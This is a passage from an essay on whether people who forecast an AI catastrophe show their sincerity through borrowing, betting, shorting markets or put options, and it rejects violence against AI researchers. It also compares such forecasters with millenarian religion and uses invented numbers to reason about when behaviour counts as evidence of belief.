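Caplan is right about people who are nearly certain the world will end. Someone who earns $50,000 a year after tax and sees a 90% chance of the end should want to borrow about $73,000 on his terms, rather than $250. But she should borrow on those terms only if she thinks the chance is above 50%. Less pessimistic people should also want to borrow if loans are cheaper, and Chow and colleagues point out that anyone who thinks bond markets are underestimating AI can borrow cheaply. However, few people can borrow several years' pay at 2% above inflation except to buy a house.

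### Bets that don't depend on the end

People can also bet on something that happens while everyone is still alive. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). It breaks even if the chance is 20%:

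$60,000 ÷ $300,000 = 0.2

Someone who thinks such growth is 30% likely should be glad to take that side, even though she expects to lose. If no boom comes, her loss won't show that she was insincere or even that 30% was unreasonable.

Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that covers dramatic economic change in either direction by the end of 2044. Karnofsky, who suspects that AI will transform the world economy, could therefore bet without deciding whether the change would be good or bad. But neither bet tests whether anyone expects extinction.

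Another proposal is to bet that a government will restrict AI, for example by stopping the construction of data centres. A pessimist who won would have longer to enjoy the money, because the restriction would make an early catastrophe less likely. But the bet would mostly show what she expected politicians to do, and it would give the person betting against her a small reason to oppose the restriction.

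### Why aren't they short the market?

Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, and many of them fear an AI catastrophe. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), Cowen asked effective altruists whether they had thought through shorting the market, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. He considered most of their answers superficial, including "But I don't know when the world is going to end!"

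That answer is better than he allows. Suppose a woman shorts $10,000 of shares in 2026, their price triples by 2031, and then AI kills everyone. She was right about the catastrophe but lost $20,000. If prices fall only when everyone dies, she can't collect a profit either. The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, likewise thinks shorting would be a terrible idea if AI boosts the economy enormously, which he considers most likely, and pointless if AI kills everyone.

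Cowen replied that worriers could keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so it pays off if the market falls below that price. Puts that pay only after a very large fall are cheap, and the buyer can't lose more than she paid. Cowen expects most bad scenarios to include a frightening period before the end, when she could cash in.

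Buying puts is a much better proposal than simple shorting, but whether she should do it depends on her forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $5,000 buys puts that pay $250,000 if the market halves within a year. Suppose also that the market has a 1% yearly chance of halving for ordinary reasons, and that half of all AI catastrophes would begin with such a crash, early enough for her to collect.

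- If she gives catastrophe a 20% chance over 20 years, her yearly chance of collecting is about 1.6%. The puts return about $3,900 on average, less than they cost.
- If she gives it a 50% chance over five years, her yearly chance is about 7.5%. They return nearly $19,000 on average.

In the first case, she might still buy the puts as insurance, but only if she would live long enough after the crash to use the money. In the second, Cowen's question is fair, and she should have an answer to it. She could say, for example, that she expects no warning or that the money would be useless by then.

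Another way to bet on turmoil is to buy funds that gain when share prices become more volatile. These funds are expensive to hold until the turmoil comes. A forum writer found that one of them lost 90% of its value in about five years. Even at its peak during the Covid crash, it only returned to its price from about three and a half years earlier.

*Betting on AI risk* lists two common replies to Cowen from people who worry about AI. One is that markets can't price an unforeseeable event. The other is that they bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and got rich. Buying those shares shows that they expected AI to advance quickly, but not that they expected it to be dangerous. Someone who thought AI would cure cancer and harm nobody would have bought the same shares.

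Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, defends people worried about AI by arguing that the opposite of their view, for an investor, is that AI is a bubble. He has mostly heard optimistic investment advice from them, and some recommend options that pay off if share prices rise rapidly. He finds it "a little embarrassing" that their view isn't easier to distinguish from optimism about AI. But people who disagree about whether anyone will be alive in 2033 can still agree about share prices up to 2032.

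In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Cowen also argued that if markets won't fall before extinction, then people who worry about AI are predicting that neither events nor their own arguments will persuade any more investors. He took this as a sign that their argument is weak. But markets could hold up even if more investors were persuaded, because an investor who became convinced that there was a 20% chance of extinction could still keep her shares for the other 80%. Cowen does have a good point against anyone who claims that no evidence could persuade people before it is too late, because that person should explain what persuaded her.

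People who call AI a bubble can bet on their view more easily than people who expect AGI to kill them, because they expect to be alive to collect the winnings. Yet if one of them keeps her pension in a fund full of technology shares, hardly anyone accuses her of lying.

### Why not resort to violence?

In a 2023 essay for Time magazine, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems, and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a data centre that broke it. Some critics called this an incitement to violence. The most extreme form of the sincerity challenge is to ask why people who share his fears don't attack data centres or researchers themselves.

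Believing that a danger is grave doesn't commit anyone to violence. A person would also have to believe that violence would work, that peaceful methods wouldn't work as well, and that they had a right to hurt people. There are strong reasons to reject all three beliefs. Companies in several countries are developing advanced AI, so attacking one wouldn't stop the others. An attack would also give governments a reason to treat campaigners as terrorists and make it much harder to win support for the laws and treaties that might reduce the danger.

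Killing AI researchers would also be wrong. They have families and rights, most of them intend no harm, and a private citizen's forecast gives her no authority to kill them. Supporting a treaty that governments enforce doesn't commit someone to private violence, just as supporting the police doesn't commit someone to becoming a vigilante.

People already accept this about other beliefs. Many vegetarians think factory farms torture billions of animals, yet nearly all of them would condemn an attack on a farmer. Few people conclude that these vegetarians don't really care about animals. One reply to the financial version of the challenge similarly raises the question of whether people who feared nuclear war were hypocrites if they didn't make extreme financial decisions.

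The violent version of the question is also irresponsible, because a listener who takes it seriously could kill people. The worst result of taking the pension question seriously is poverty in old age.

### Is it like waiting for the Second Coming?

Some critics compare people who expect AGI soon with religious groups that expect the end of the world. Such groups provide useful evidence of how sincere believers behave. Some early Christians expected Jesus to return within their lifetimes. In his first letter to the Corinthians, Paul recommends that unmarried people stay unmarried, partly because time is short. But the second letter to the Thessalonians tells church members who have stopped working that they should earn their own living, and warns readers not to believe that the day of the Lord has already come.

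Later Christians still expected the Second Coming while they planted orchards and built cathedrals that took more than a century to finish. Most of them were presumably sincere. They had good reason to keep working because they didn't know the date, and many thought God wanted them to. People who expect AGI can't appeal to a divine command to carry on, but they are also uncertain about the date.

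The comparison is much weaker as evidence that the forecast is false, because it concerns how a group behaves, not why it holds its belief. But it is fair to ask what forecasters will do if they are wrong. One commenter in a forum discussion of religion and AI disliked how some religious groups had repeatedly made failed predictions without admitting fault. He wanted people with short timelines to acknowledge it if AGI failed to arrive.

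Another commenter replied that this applied mainly to people who were very confident. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance within 20 years and a 20% chance of taking more than 60. If 60 years pass without it, something has happened that she thought had a one in five chance. A listener who began evenly divided between her forecast and certainty that AGI would take longer than that should then give hers a chance of:

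0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1) ≈ 17%

So her forecast would be much less credible but not refuted, whereas Camping's was refuted in a day. But nobody should have to wait 60 years to judge a forecaster. She can also predict what AI will be able to do next year, or how quickly companies will adopt it, which people can check sooner.

### Carrying on as normal

Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, takes short timelines seriously but intends to live much as before. She describes moving between a Fast World, in which everything may change within a few years, and a Slow World of ordinary time. She can bear the Fast World only for minutes or hours. She admits that living in the Slow World is a form of denial but recommends it anyway. She adds that people who work on the risks of AI should do that work in the Fast World.

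One of Sarah's reasons is that when a friend gets engaged, she wants to share the hope of decades of happiness, and when someone dies, she wants to feel the loss of all the years they would have had together. She also fears coming to pity commuters and students for making plans she considers doomed. She thinks that feeling they have very little time pushes people into impulsive choices about money, sex and drinking that they later regret.

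Sarah's most effective reply to the charge of insincerity is that she likes her life, including coffee in bed on Sundays, familiar television and the pub on the corner. Critics who expect a believer to travel the world or run up debts assume that everyone would want to do this with five years left. If Sarah would go to the same pub whether or not she expected AGI soon, her going there isn't evidence of what she expects.

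C. S. Lewis, whom she cites, made a similar argument in 1948 about the atomic bomb. He thought that if it came, people should be working, bathing the children or playing darts, not huddled together in fear. This is good advice for someone whose worrying achieves nothing, but it is less helpful to someone who could do something about the danger, or who has to decide this year whether to freeze her eggs.

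Sarah's advice to delude oneself is also riskier than she suggests. If she avoids thinking about AGI altogether, she may avoid needless worry but also neglect precautions. A person can celebrate a friend's engagement wholeheartedly without being certain that the couple will have fifty years together, since people have always married without knowing that. Sarah could instead set aside a day or two each year to review her savings and plans, then go back to the Slow World.

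### When is behaviour good evidence?

An action is strong evidence of a belief if people who hold the belief are much more likely to take that action than people who only claim to hold it. Suppose 90% of people who sincerely expect AGI pay into a pension, and so do 95% of those who merely say they expect it. A critic who thought a woman was 50% likely to be sincere should lower that only to about 49% when he learns that she pays into a pension.

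Now suppose that 30% of sincere believers would take a large pay cut to work on preventing a catastrophe, but only 3% of pretenders would. If she has taken such a cut, he should raise his estimate to 91%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a large financial sacrifice can be much stronger evidence of her sincerity than an ordinary pension is against it. A job at an AI company is weaker evidence, because it may pay very well. Yglesias says he wishes, financially, that he had taken the advice to join Anthropic for its shares.

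The challenge is strongest against someone who gives a very high chance of catastrophe within a few years and has changed nothing in her life, including her work, savings, donations and time with her family. She owes people an explanation if she wants them to act on her forecast. She might say that she already lives as she would want to, that she can't afford to change, or that she tried to change and failed. If she has never thought about whether to change, she may still be sincerely afraid, but a figure like "99%" probably expresses how worried she is and isn't a number she has worked out.

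*You can't really bet on doom* concludes that Bloom's professor would have been more convincing if he had shown he had considered what his forecast meant for his own life. Bloom could also have asked what the professor had changed since his forecast became so high. A new job, a donation or a cancelled building project could reveal more than whether he still had a pension.
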